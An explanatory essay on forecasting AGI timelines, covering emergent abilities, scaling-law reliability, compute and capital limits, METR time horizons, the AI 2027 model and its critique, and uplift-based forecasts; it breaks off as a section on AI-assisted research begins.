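Researchers have often reported "emergent abilities", which are missing in small models and appear suddenly in larger ones. *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) argues that many of these jumps come from how researchers score the answers.

For example, if a model has to produce a ten-digit number and gets each digit right with probability p, independently of the others, the chance that the whole number is right is p<sup>10</sup>. The table shows what happens as p rises steadily:

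| Chance that each digit is right | Average number of wrong digits | Chance that the whole answer is right |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5 | 0.1% |
| 70% | 3 | 3% |
| 90% | 1 | 35% |
| 95% | 0.5 | 60% |
| 99% | 0.1 | 90% |

A researcher who counts only perfect answers sees almost no improvement and then a sudden leap, even though counting wrong digits would show gradual improvement.

Schaeffer and colleagues examined the jumps in performance that others had reported on BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests. More than 92% of the jumps appeared under just two scoring rules, which give full credit for an exactly right answer and none for anything else. When the researchers instead scored the GPT-3 family's arithmetic by counting wrong digits, the jumps disappeared. Using more test questions, they found that even the small models did better than chance. They also produced apparent jumps in image-processing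 networks, where nobody had reported any, by choosing a strict enough score.

This makes AI progress look less mysterious, but it helps forecasters less than it might seem to. An answer that is 90% right is of little use to someone who needs a correct bank transfer or a working program, so usefulness really does jump, even if the underlying ability improved gradually. To predict that jump, a forecaster has to find a suitable gradual measure in advance, which is much easier for adding numbers than for running a research project.

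Some jumps in performance may not come from how tasks are scored. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) reports that on some tasks, performance starts to improve only after loss falls below a certain level. If that is right, a lack of improvement so far on a task is weak evidence about whether models will keep failing at it or soon succeed, because nobody knows the level until some model has reached it.

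### How often particular tasks follow a formula

Even multiple-choice tests are harder to predict than loss. Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues explain in *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (2024) that a forecaster has to predict the probability of the wrong options as well as the right one. For example, if a larger model raised the probability of the right answer from 30% to 35% and that of a tempting wrong answer from 25% to 40%, it would be better at predicting the right answer but would now get the question wrong.

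Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study to see how often performance followed a simple curve as loss fell. It did so on only 18 tasks (39%). On the others, performance got worse, rose and fell, jumped suddenly, or was too noisy or showed too little trend to forecast usefully.

Small changes in the experiment could also change the pattern. On a test of common-sense questions, performance rose and fell in one study but followed a clean curve in another, which differed in the number of answer choices and in other ways. Measuring loss on different text could even reverse which of two training collections seemed better. Many of the models in this comparison were small, with 20 million to one billion parameters, so 39% is not an estimate for today's leading systems. Still, it shows that a forecaster can't assume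 a task will follow a reliable curve without checking.

More flexible methods predict performance better. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) describes a neural network that uses the training records of many public models to learn how performance tends to develop. Its predictions on 66 tasks were off by an average of 2.0 percentage points, compared with 3.6 for a standard curve, and it worked for families of models it had not seen. *Predicting Task Performance with Context-aware Scaling Laws* (2025) reports accurate predictions across a thousandfold range of training compute when the formula also includes the amount of text the model receives with each question.

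Both results suggest that some of the apparent irregularity comes from poor formulas, so it may shrink with better ones. But these methods predict scores on existing tests, for models similar to those used to fit them. Many recent gains have also come from training after pretraining, and *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) notes that, as a result, models with similar pretraining compute perform very differently.

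These irregularities matter more for strict definitions of AGI. An average over many tasks can rise smoothly while performance on some of them stays flat, and that average is enough to forecast a better product. But if AGI must match people at virtually every cognitive task, its arrival depends on the tasks that improve last, and smooth curves are least likely to help forecast those.

### Reinforcement learning and time spent answering

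Scaling laws for reinforcement learning are newer and have a different shape. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, fitted an S-shaped curve to the share of mathematics problems that a model solved. In slightly simplified notation, it is

R = R<sub>0</sub> + (M − R<sub>0</sub>) / (1 + (H / C)<sup>s</sup>)

R is the success rate after training with computing power C, and R<sub>0</sub> is the starting rate. M is the ceiling the method approaches, H is the computing power that gives half the total gain, and s sets how steep the curve is. If a model starts at 31%, has a ceiling of 61% and s is 1, it reaches 46% when C equals H. Tripling the computing power then adds 7.5 percentage points, and tripling it again adds 4.5.

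Khatri and colleagues fitted the curve to the first half of a run that took 100,000 hours of processor time, and it predicted the second half closely. They also found that different methods have different ceilings. Using more precise arithmetic in the model's final layer raised the estimated ceiling from 52% to 61%, and a larger model had a higher ceiling. A curve that levels off therefore shows the limit of one method and one model, and researchers may be able to raise that limit with a fairly minor change.

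Forecasts are less reliable outside the kind of task the model trains on. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) fitted two curves to the first 200 steps of training: an S-curve and one that keeps rising by the same amount with each doubling of computing power. Both matched the data almost perfectly. The researchers then extended training to 350 steps, nearly doubling the computing power. A model trained only on mathematics stayed closer to the curve that keeps rising, while one trained on mathematics and programming levelled off. Predictions were good for mathematics but less reliable for programming and planning.

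Nobody could have predicted from the first 200 steps which of the two curves each model would follow. A doubling of computing power is also a short test, because it covers only about five months of progress. Epoch AI, which tracks the inputs to AI, estimates that the computing power used for leading training runs has grown about fivefold a year since 2020.

Developers can also spend more computing power when a model answers, by letting it reason for longer or make many attempts. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success in n independent attempts is

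1 − (1 − p)<sup>n</sup>

A model that solves a problem once in 1,000 attempts on average has about a 64% chance of solving it at least once in 1,024 attempts. Repeated attempts are very useful when a computer can pick out the correct answer, as with a formal proof, but they help little when nobody can tell which attempt is right.

More attempts also don't help with problems a model has no chance of solving. In one of Cheng and colleagues' planning tests, a model solved 3.8% of problems on average with one attempt and 34% with 1,024. If every problem had had a 3.8% chance of being solved, 1,024 attempts would have solved nearly all of them, so most must have had a far lower chance. After reinforcement learning, the figures rose to 9.9% and 51%, so the training had brought more problems within the model's reach. On most of the mathematics tests, however, training raised the single-attempt score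 but reduced the number of problems the model could solve in 1,024 attempts. A higher single-attempt score therefore doesn't show whether reinforcement learning has enabled a model to solve new problems or only made it more reliable on those it could already solve.

### Why past trends deserve some trust

Many technologies have improved at fairly steady rates for decades, so a forecaster may trust a trend without fully understanding its cause. Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, tested how reliable such trends are, using historical costs for 53 technologies, including transistors and beer. For various past dates, they forecast later costs from only the previous few years of data, then compared the resulting 6,391 forecasts with the actual costs.

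They treat each trend as a random walk with drift. The logarithm of the cost changes every year by a constant amount, the drift, plus a random surprise. A good or bad year permanently moves the starting point for the next one, so the surprises add up and the cost doesn't return to its old line. The forecaster also has to estimate the drift from limited data, and any mistake in it grows with every year of the forecast. The expected squared error is therefore proportional to

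τ + τ² / m

where τ is the number of years ahead and m is the number of past yearly changes used. The first term comes from the accumulated surprises and the second from the mistake in the drift.

With five years of past data, the expression equals 2.8 for a forecast two years ahead and 30 for one ten years ahead. The typical error is the square root, so it is about 3.3 times as large at ten years. Transistors make a useful example, because their cost fell by about 39% a year. The ranges below should contain the result about two times in three:

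| Years ahead | Forecast | Likely range |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.7 times cheaper | 1.8 to 4.1 times |
| 3 | 4.5 times cheaper | 2.7 to 7.6 times |
| 10 | 148 times cheaper | 40 to 550 times |

Transistors predicted to reach a given level in two years would typically reach it about ten months early or late. For predictions ten years ahead, the typical error would be about two and a half years. Real errors were somewhat larger than this simple version implies, because surprises in neighbouring years tended to go in the same direction.

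Farmer and Lafond's data support short timelines on the question of whether trends will continue. Short timelines require AI's measured trends to hold for only two or three years, and technology trends have usually held for that long. Some trends in the data changed suddenly, but these changes were not common or large enough to make forecasts based on the trends useless.

The evidence is weaker for AI than for a typical technology in the sample. Farmer and Lafond began with 66 technologies and dropped 13 that had not clearly improved, including nuclear power, which became more expensive. They identified those 13 from the full record, which a forecaster partway through it would not have had. Technologies that improved faster were also harder to predict. DNA sequencing, whose cost fell by more than half each year, improved fastest and was the least predictable. AI training compute has grown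 faster than DNA sequencing improved.

Farmer and Lafond forecast the cost of technologies that already existed, so their results are evidence about whether AI's trends will continue, but not about whether those trends lead to AGI.

### Whether the inputs can keep growing

In *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* (October 2026), Epoch AI reports that the capacity of newly added AI chips has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from about sixfold in 2023. Signs of a further slowdown are not statistically significant and may reflect a pause before Nvidia's next generation of chips.

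Training runs have grown faster than this, at about five times a year since 2020. If both rates continued, the share of new chips needed for the largest run would double every year. That share still has room to grow. The largest run with a public estimate on Epoch AI's list, Grok 4's, used about 5 × 10<sup>26</sup> operations. In January 2026, The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* put the world's AI chips at the equivalent of more than 15 million H100s, an Nvidia chip used as a common unit. At 40% of their rated speed, that many H100s could do all of Grok 4's training in about a day.

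No company can use all of the world's chips, however, and each company needs many of its own to serve customers. If one company used a tenth of the world's chips for a single 100-day training run, the run could have about ten times the computing power that went into training Grok 4. If the share of the world's chips used for a single run doubled every year, it would grow tenfold in a little over three years. After that, training runs could grow only as fast as the supply of chips.

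Reinforcement learning has had a similar temporary advantage because it started small. Khatri and colleagues note that the Chinese company DeepSeek used only 3.75% as much computing power for reinforcement learning on an early reasoning model as for pretraining. A developer starting there can increase the computing power for reinforcement learning about 27-fold before it uses as much as pretraining. OpenAI increased it more than tenfold between its first two generations of reasoning models. Once reinforcement learning takes up a large part of the computing budget, it can't keep growing much faster than that budget.

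The largest data centres have grown faster than the supply of new chips, though more slowly than training runs. Epoch AI found that the computing capacity of the largest site has doubled every seven months since August 2024, or grown about 3.3 times a year. One of the largest, which Amazon built for Anthropic in New Carlisle, has the equivalent of about 700,000 H100s, needs 1.1 gigawatts of power and cost about $35 billion. Another three years at this rate would multiply the largest site's capacity by about 35. At the same cost and efficiency, it would need almost 40 gigawatts and cost $1.2 trillion. All AI worldwide now draws tens of gigawatts, about as much as New York State. Better chips would reduce the power and cost, and companies can spread their computing over several sites, but power stations and transmission lines take years to build.

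Money may become the tightest limit. In June 2026, Epoch AI projected that capital spending at Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle would exceed their operating cash flow in the third quarter of that year, after which they would have to borrow, sell shares or draw on savings. Fortune reported in October 2026 that Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta planned to spend up to $740 billion that year, compared with about $410 billion in 2025 according to Tom's Hardware. If their spending kept growing at that rate, about 80% a year, it would reach about $4.3 trillion in 2029, more than a tenth of US GDP.

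Investors might pay for continued growth in computing power if AI were earning enough. That growth therefore depends partly on AI becoming much more useful over the next few years, which is also what short-timeline forecasters are trying to predict. If revenue is lower than investors expect, spending could slow well before growth reaches any physical limit.

Training text could run short at about the same time. By one of Hoffmann and colleagues' methods, a model with one trillion parameters should train on about 26 trillion tokens, and one with ten trillion parameters on about 290 trillion. Pablo Villalobos and colleagues estimated in 2024 that public human-written text amounts to roughly 300 trillion tokens, after allowing for quality and some repetition, though the true figure could be a third of that or three times as much. A training run that used 300 trillion tokens in Chinchilla's proportions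 would need about 50 times as much computing power as Grok 4. If computing power grew fivefold a year, developers could do such a run about two and a half years after Grok 4's release in July 2025. AI-written text and reinforcement learning on checkable tasks can partly replace human text, but the scaling laws for pretraining on human text do not show how well.

These limits explain why Demski and others expect growth to slow between about 2028 and 2030, and why some forecasts of AGI peak before then. Much of the recent growth came from companies moving money, chips and power to AI from other uses, which they can't do indefinitely. Growth would then depend more on better chips and economic growth.

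If computing power grew more slowly, the same progress would take longer. An increase that takes one year at the fivefold rate would take about 21 months if computing power grew 2.5 times a year, and almost five years if it grew 1.4 times. Better algorithms could make up for some of the difference. Epoch AI estimates that the cost of running a language model at a fixed level of performance has fallen by a factor of nine to 900 a year, depending on the level. That pace may also slow if computing power for experiments grows more slowly.

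## How forecasters turn a trend into a date

Scaling laws and figures for computing power don't give a date for AGI. To get one, a forecaster needs a measure of what AI can do, a steady trend in that measure, and a level at which AI would be capable enough. The best-known measure is METR's time horizon, the length of task that an AI agent can complete with a success rate of about 50%. Task length is how long a skilled person takes, and the AI is usually several times faster.

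### Timing people and fitting a curve

Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, introduced the time horizon with 170 tasks. The tasks are mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and a computer can mark every answer. One of the shortest, which takes a person three seconds, is to pick out the shell script from four file names. A nine-minute task is to fix a bug in the input files for a molecular simulation. One eight-hour task is to get a 30-fold speedup from a program that tests trading strategies.

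METR hired professionals with an average of about five years' experience, who made more than 800 attempts at the tasks. The time for each task is the geometric mean of the successful attempts, which one very slow person raises less than they would raise an ordinary average. For 21 tasks, the researchers had to estimate the time themselves. Each AI model then tried every task about eight times.

For each model, Kwa and colleagues fitted a curve that relates the chance of success, p, to the time a person needs, t. Their formula is equivalent to

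p = 1 / (1 + (t / h)<sup>β</sup>)

Here β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the fraction t / h is 1 and p is 50% for any β, so h is the 50% time horizon.

OpenAI's o3 had a 50% horizon of 110 minutes. The task length at which models succeed 80% of the time was four to six times shorter. If o3's was five times shorter, the curve gives it an 80% chance of success on a 22-minute task, 50% on a 110-minute task and 20% on a task of about nine hours.

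A model with a two-hour horizon can't necessarily do every two-hour task. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives the example of GPT-5, which has a horizon of 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

### How fast the horizon has grown

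In 2019, GPT-2 had a horizon of two seconds. From then until early 2025, the horizon of the best models doubled about every seven months (207 days, with a 95% confidence interval of 166 to 240 days). Because o3 was clearly above the trend line, Kwa and colleagues suspected that growth had sped up in 2024.

In January 2026, METR revised the test and increased the number of tasks to 228. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) gives a doubling time of 196 days since 2019, 131 days since 2023 and 89 days since 2024. The old tasks gave 165 days since 2023 and 109 since 2024, so some of the apparent acceleration came from the new tasks. They lowered the estimated time horizon of one version of GPT-4 by 57% and raised GPT-5's by 55%, which makes the line between them steeper.

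Another part of the acceleration may come from using people's time to measure difficulty. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) found that tasks that take people 30 minutes are hardly more difficult for AI than tasks that take two minutes. Lengthening the time horizon from three minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than lengthening it from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. GPT-4 had a horizon of about three and a half minutes in 2023, so the fast trend since then includes the easier increase.

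In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) tested what happens if METR's estimates of how long tasks take humans are wrong. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, but the horizons themselves could be too long or too short by a factor of 2.3 if the people METR timed were unusually slow or fast.

### Running out of hard tasks

METR soon had too few difficult tasks to measure the best models. The January test had 31 tasks of eight hours or more, but METR had timed people on only five of them. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) described the test as nearly saturated, meaning the best models could already do most of it.

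Ajeya Cotra, a forecaster who now works at METR, predicted in mid-January that the longest horizon would reach 24 hours by the end of 2026. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) wrote in early March that this prediction already seemed much too conservative. METR had estimated Claude Opus 4.6's horizon at about 12 hours, up from about five for a model released two and a half months earlier. But the 95% confidence interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, a range of 3.6 doublings. In May, METR warned that its measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

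*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026) updated METR's measurements on 20 November. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites a report by The Information that GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a work week, and that the horizon doubles roughly every 3.6 months. METR's new test includes much longer tasks, so it can measure longer horizons than the January version could. The lengths of these tasks are estimates, however, because few people will spend months on a task for METR to time.

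METR also tried tasks that depend on judgment. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), AI models designed new tests of AI for METR's researchers, who found none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. The rapid growth in time horizons is therefore good evidence about tasks that a computer can check, but much weaker evidence about the rest of a researcher's job.

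### The date formula

If the horizon keeps doubling at a constant rate, the time until it reaches some target is

wait = doubling time × log<sub>2</sub>(target ÷ present horizon)

The number of doublings needed is the base-2 logarithm of the ratio of the target horizon to the present one. If the present horizon is 16 hours and the target is one work-year, or 2,000 hours, the target is 125 times as long and takes about seven doublings to reach. Counting from May 2026, the target would be reached in September 2028 if each doubling takes four months (28 months in total), or in June 2030 if each takes seven (49 months).

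An error in the doubling time matters more the further away the target is, because it affects every doubling. An error in the target or the present horizon shifts the date by a fixed number of months. For example, if the present horizon is 2.3 times shorter than METR's estimate, the date is about five months later at a four-month doubling time.

The horizon that a forecast targets is itself a judgment. Kokotajlo and his colleague Eli Lifland forecast when a company will have an Automated Coder, an AI good enough that a leading AI company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. In AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo cut the horizon he thought an Automated Coder would need from three years to one because Opus 4.6 had impressed him. Going from one year to three takes about 1.6 doublings, so with a doubling time of four months,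 the change moves the forecast about six months earlier.

A reader of the AI Futures Project's December 2025 forecast noticed that Lifland had set his target at about 125 years, compared with Kokotajlo's old target of three years. With a constant four-month doubling time, the higher target would put the Automated Coder about 21 months later. A high target is one way to allow for the difference between METR's tidy tasks and real work, but nobody has measured how high it should be.

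### From test tasks to real work

The people METR timed had no background knowledge of each task, much like new contractors. Kwa and colleagues found that contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as a software project's maintainers to fix the same problems. AI's success rates matched the contractors' times, so a 16-hour horizon may correspond to only one to three hours of an experienced employee's work.

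Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, finds an even larger gap. He estimated METR-style horizons from the models' scores on a combined index of benchmarks and compared them with the horizons that OpenAI and Google report for work inside their companies. At 80% success, the METR-style horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's.

The formula converts such differences into months:

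| Change in what the forecaster measures | Ratio | Added wait, four-month doubling | Added wait, seven-month doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target of three work-years instead of one | 3 | 6 months | 11 months |
| 80% success instead of 50% | About 5 | 9 months | 16 months |
| Time taken by experienced maintainers instead of contractors | 5–18 | 9–17 months | 16–29 months |
| OpenAI's internal work instead of METR-style tasks | 33 | 20 months | 35 months |

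Some of these delays reflect the same problem, so adding them all together would count it more than once. But any one of them can move a forecast by a large part of the two or three years in dispute.

The table also assumes that real work follows the same trend from a lower starting point. Kwa and colleagues found that models did worse on messier tasks but improved at them at a similar rate, which gives this assumption some support. Naam disagrees, and reports that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly than the METR trend between June and October 2026. If he is right, the delay will be longer than 20 months and will keep growing. But the data cover only four months at one company, and some of the requests may have been impossible to fulfil.

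Models also do worse on direct tests of real work than their time horizons might suggest. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) gave six models tasks from Epoch AI's own work, and none met the standard Epoch AI sets for an employee.

### The model behind *AI 2027*

The timeline model published with *AI 2027* predicts when the leading company will have a "superhuman coder", an AI that can do any coding task that the company's best engineer does, much faster and more cheaply. One of its two methods extends METR's trend. It starts in 2025 with an 80% horizon of 15 minutes, which initially doubles every four and a half months. Lifland set the horizon required for a superhuman coder at ten years, and his co-author Nikola Jurkovic set it at a month and a half. The model also allows for AI speeding up research.

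The forecasters gave roughly equal weight to two kinds of growth. In the exponential version, every doubling takes equally long. In the "superexponential" version, each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before, so n doublings take

4.5 × (1 − 0.9<sup>n</sup>) / 0.1 months

As n grows, 0.9<sup>n</sup> shrinks towards zero and the total approaches 45 months. The horizon therefore becomes infinite after 45 months, however short it was at the start.

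In June 2025, a computational physicist who writes as titotal published a long critique of the model that focused mainly on this curve. Going from 15 minutes to ten work-years takes about 16 doublings. Without allowing for faster research, those doublings take 73 months if growth is exponential and 37 months if it is superexponential.

A Reddit user tried starting the model at 15 nanoseconds instead of 15 minutes, and the most likely date for a superhuman coder was still in 2026. The lower start adds 36 doublings, which would take more than 13 years at a constant rate but add only eight months on the model's superexponential curve. AI's present ability therefore has very little influence on the date a forecaster gets from this curve.

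### Whether growth should speed up

Lifland and Kokotajlo expect faster growth mainly because an AI better than people at tasks of every length would have an infinite horizon. An exponential trend never reaches infinity, so growth would have to become faster than exponential before AI reached that level.

In the comments on their December 2025 forecast, Kokotajlo pointed a sceptical reader to a simple model of how this might happen. AI starts a task ahead of a person because it knows more, but gains less from each extra hour. The person catches up after

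AI's head start ÷ (person's gain per hour − AI's gain per hour)

If an AI starts ten points ahead of a person and gains four points an hour while the person gains five, the person catches up after ten hours, which is the AI's horizon. If the AI gains 4.5 points an hour, its horizon is 20 hours, and at 4.9 it is 100. At five points an hour, the person never catches up. A steady improvement in the AI's hourly gain makes its horizon grow faster and faster.

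The reader, a physicist, replied that AI doesn't need an infinite horizon to be superhuman. A software engineer's career may contain only ten years of uninterrupted programming, so a ten-year horizon would be enough. Chess programs far outplay people even though they can't solve infinitely long puzzles. Kokotajlo agreed that a forecaster could reasonably use exponential growth with a lower target.

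The simple model makes it plausible that growth will speed up eventually, but it doesn't show when that will start or why each doubling should take 10% less time. Titotal also doubted that longer tasks get easier in this way for language models, which have far fewer year-long projects than hour-long ones to learn from.

### What the critique changed

Titotal had two other main objections. The model poorly matched both the past growth of the horizon and how much AI had already sped up research. Many different curves could fit METR's few data points and give very different dates, yet the original model treated the starting horizon and the 10% figure as exactly known. Titotal concluded that people shouldn't base important decisions on the model.

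Lifland and his colleagues replied that a bug had caused much of the poor fit. After they corrected it, the superexponential curve fitted the past much better, though the exponential one fitted worse. They admitted that they had not checked the model against past data before publishing it, and that they were lucky the corrected superexponential curve looked so good. They also accepted that they had not explained the case for superexponential growth well, but said they should have given such growth more weight.

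The forecasters paid titotal $500 for finding mistakes. Correcting the main one pushed the median date for a superhuman coder back by about nine months. After all the changes suggested by titotal, another critic and the forecasters themselves, the median from the METR-based method with Lifland's settings moved from August 2027 to November 2029. The chance of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 fell from about 55% to about 30%.

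They disagreed that the model was bad, arguing that a student deciding whether to go to law school has to make some assumption about AGI, and that someone who ignores it is in effect assuming it is far away. This is a good reason to build a model, but not to have much confidence in this one. The corrections moved the date by 27 months, which is about as long as a short timeline. Lifland had allowed for unknown mistakes by setting his own median at 2030, later than any of these results.

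### Three forecasts in nine months

In December 2025, the AI Futures Project replaced the model with one that simulates how computing power and AI-assisted research improve AI. Readers described the new forecast for full coding automation as three or four years later than the old one. One called this a drastic slowdown and wrote that they now trusted the group less. Kokotajlo answered that his median had been 2028 when *AI 2027* came out, and Lifland's had been in the early 2030s.

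The next forecast, in April 2026, put the Automated Coder about 18 months earlier. Kokotajlo's median moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. Kokotajlo shortened his estimate of the current doubling time from 5.5 months to four because METR had revised its test and new models had continued the fast trend. He also lowered his target.

Together, these two changes shorten the date formula's estimate by 19 months. Starting from a horizon of 16 hours, reaching three work-years takes 47 months if the horizon doubles every 5.5 months, while reaching one work-year takes 28 months if it doubles every four. The reduction is close to the change in Kokotajlo's median, although his full model is more complicated. Depending on which doubling time is used, about a third to a half of the reduction comes from lowering the target, and the choice of target is a judgment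 rather than a measurement.

Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, published their next forecast in August. They acknowledged that nobody knows which time horizon corresponds to an Automated Coder, or whether any finite one does. For this reason they added two other methods, based on AI companies' revenue and on coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers' work. These were their overall forecasts:

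| Forecaster | 10% chance by | 50% chance by | 90% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | January 2027 | November 2027 | April 2030 |
| Halstead | January 2027 | January 2029 | January 2050 |
| Lifland | June 2027 | January 2030 | October 2070 |

The group's forecast assumes that AI develops as fast as is technically possible, with no government slowing it down. Its dates are for automated coding, and AGI could come later. The group revised its forecast again in November 2026.

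### Forecasting from uplift

The simplest version of the uplift method assumes that uplift minus one grows exponentially. An uplift of 1 means that AI makes no difference, so subtracting one leaves only AI's contribution. The wait is

doubling time × log<sub>2</sub>[(uplift needed − 1) ÷ (uplift now − 1)]

Kokotajlo estimated a current uplift of 2, a doubling time of five months and a threshold of 20 for the Automated Coder. AI's contribution, which is the uplift minus 1, has to rise from 1 to 19. That takes about 4.25 doublings, or 21 months. Counting from mid-August 2026, that gives a date of May 2028.

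An uncertain threshold matters less here than it does for time horizons. The group's full model suggests a threshold of 32 instead of 20, and using it adds only three or four months. Present uplift is harder to establish. A METR study had found an uplift of 1.04 to 1.2, probably an underestimate because people who expected AI to help them were less willing to take part. In an April 2026 survey, Anthropic's employees gave an average of 4. These are the dates for different starting points, with the threshold kept at 20:

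| Uplift in August 2026 | Doubling every 3.5 months | Doubling every 5 months | Doubling every 10 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | July 2028 | May 2029 | February 2032 |
| 2 | November 2027 | May 2028 | March 2030 |
| 4 | May 2027 | September 2027 | November 2028 |

The doubling time of 3.5 months comes from Anthropic's surveys, in which employees' estimates of AI's help rose from 1.25 to 4 in seven months. The raw numbers imply doubling about every two months, but Lifland and colleagues adjusted for an unusually strong new model. They expect employees to overestimate AI's help. A constant exaggeration would affect the doubling time less than the level of the estimates, but employees might also have become more enthusiastic over those months. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) came too late for this forecast.

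Going from an uplift of 2 to 20 may also be harder than it looks. Suppose AI does some coding tasks in no time, while people do the rest at their usual speed. At an uplift of 2, people still do half the original work, and at 20 they do only 5%. The trend can continue only if AI takes over almost all the tasks it currently does worst.

The group's full model includes such differences in difficulty, but assumes that AI will eventually be able to do every coding task. Lifland and colleagues consider it unrealistic that people would always remain better at some. Their assumption is reasonable in the long run, but a sceptic would question whether AI will be able to do the last of these tasks within two years, and extending the uplift trend doesn't show that it will.

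### Grading the predictions

Forecasters can also compare a detailed scenario with what has happened since. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) did this in February in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* and found that measured progress had been about 65% as fast as predicted. They raised the figure to about 75% in July and to 70–90% in August.

The results varied a great deal:

- **Programming tests.** They had predicted that the best score on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems, would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025. It reached 74.5%.
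- **Revenue.** OpenAI's yearly revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly more than the $18 billion they had predicted.
- **Company value.** OpenAI was worth $500 billion in October 2025, a level that companies in the scenario had reached in June.
- **Time horizons.** Growth was at 1.04 times the pace of a typical run of their original model, but only 0.66 times that of the curve they had published, which contained an error.

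Most of Kokotajlo and Lifland's descriptive predictions for 2025 were on schedule, including the spread of coding agents that work on their own for long stretches. Few AI forecasts are this detailed, and progress at 65–75% of the very fast pace they predicted is still fast. This is good evidence that they understood where AI was heading in the short term.

The exact percentage is less reliable. Kokotajlo and Lifland graded their own work, and in February their averages ranged from 58% to 84% depending on how they combined the predictions. In August they dropped some old predictions, including the benchmark predictions for mid-2025, which had been among the worst. Dropping these predictions may account for some of the later improvement.

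The forecasters use the pace of progress to produce another date. In April, they calculated that progress at 65% of the speed in *AI 2027* would lead to an Automated Coder in 2028, and in August that 75% would lead to one in mid-2027. But the predictions they could grade mostly extended existing trends. The part of the scenario in which AIs working as researchers find new methods and speed up progress hadn't been tested yet.

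### When several methods agree

In August, methods based on time horizons, uplift and revenue all gave Kokotajlo nearly the same date, which he found striking. Lifland and colleagues saw this agreement as a somewhat encouraging sign that their forecasts were robust.

When three forecasting methods agree on an early date, how encouraging that is depends on whether each could be wrong independently of the others. Suppose someone gives the date a 30% chance, and each method supports it with a likelihood ratio of 2. If the methods are independent, the combined ratio is 8 and the probability rises to 77%. If they all measure the same thing, the ratio stays at 2 and the probability rises only to 46%.

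These methods are closer to the second case. When a new model gets better at long coding tasks, its time horizon rises, engineers get more help from it, and customers pay more for it. All three methods also use the same model of how computing power and research will grow, and the same people chose the numbers. Lifland and colleagues tried not to look at the results while choosing them, but said they might still have been biased towards their existing views. Lifland had seen the simple uplift model's results before setting his own numbers for uplift.

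Agreement among the three methods protects the forecast against some mistakes. If METR's tasks had been badly unrepresentative, for instance, the time-horizon trend might have given a very different date from the revenue trend. But all three methods assume that AI's coding ability will keep improving smoothly until companies no longer need human engineers. If AI lacks some ability that the last part of the job requires, all three dates will be too early.

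The forecasters used the same model and discussed the same evidence, but their medians are more than two years apart, and their 90th-percentile dates range from 2030 to 2070. They use the model to work out what follows from their assumptions, but they have to choose many of those assumptions by judgment.

### What frequent revisions mean

A forecaster who never revised their dates while AI was moving this fast would be hard to trust, but the direction of each revision should be hard to predict. If Kokotajlo expected his next forecast to give an earlier date, he should already have moved his current one. In 2025 his medians moved to later dates, and in 2026 they moved to earlier ones, so they don't show an obvious bias in one direction. Cotra's repeated underestimates are more worrying in this respect, because someone who keeps making the same kind of mistake can partly correct for it in advance.

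The reasons for a revision also matter. Kokotajlo shortened the doubling time in April 2026 in response to new measurements, but the group's bug fixes to the original model added no evidence about AI. The forecasters deserve credit for correcting their mistakes, but the corrections also mean that the earlier results warranted less confidence than they seemed to.

Between December 2025 and August 2026, Kokotajlo's median for the Automated Coder moved about two years earlier. His August forecast puts 80% of the probability in the 39 months from January 2027 to April 2030. His December median, late 2029, is close to the end of that range. If new evidence and a few changed assumptions can move the median that far in eight months, the range should probably be wider.

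With Halstead's settings, the model gave a 70% chance of an Automated Coder by January 2030 and nearly 90% by January 2035. He thought this was too confident and lowered the figures to 60% and 80%, partly to allow for problems that nobody had thought to include.

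## Whether AI-assisted research removes the need for human insight

Demski argued in his dialogue with Tsvi Benson-Tilsen that an unforeseen problem would weaken a short-timeline forecast less if AI could help people find and fix it. AI would then not need every human ability from the start, but it would have to speed up the search for missing ideas enough to find them in time.

In 2025 neither man had many measurements of this. By November 2026 there were some, mostly from inside one company.

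### From faster coding to faster progress

The feedback loop has four steps:

1. Better AI writes more of the code for AI research.
2. Researchers spend less time on code, get help with the rest of their work, and finish more research.
3. More research produces better algorithms sooner.
4. Better algorithms and more computing power produce more capable AI, which then does more of the coding and research.

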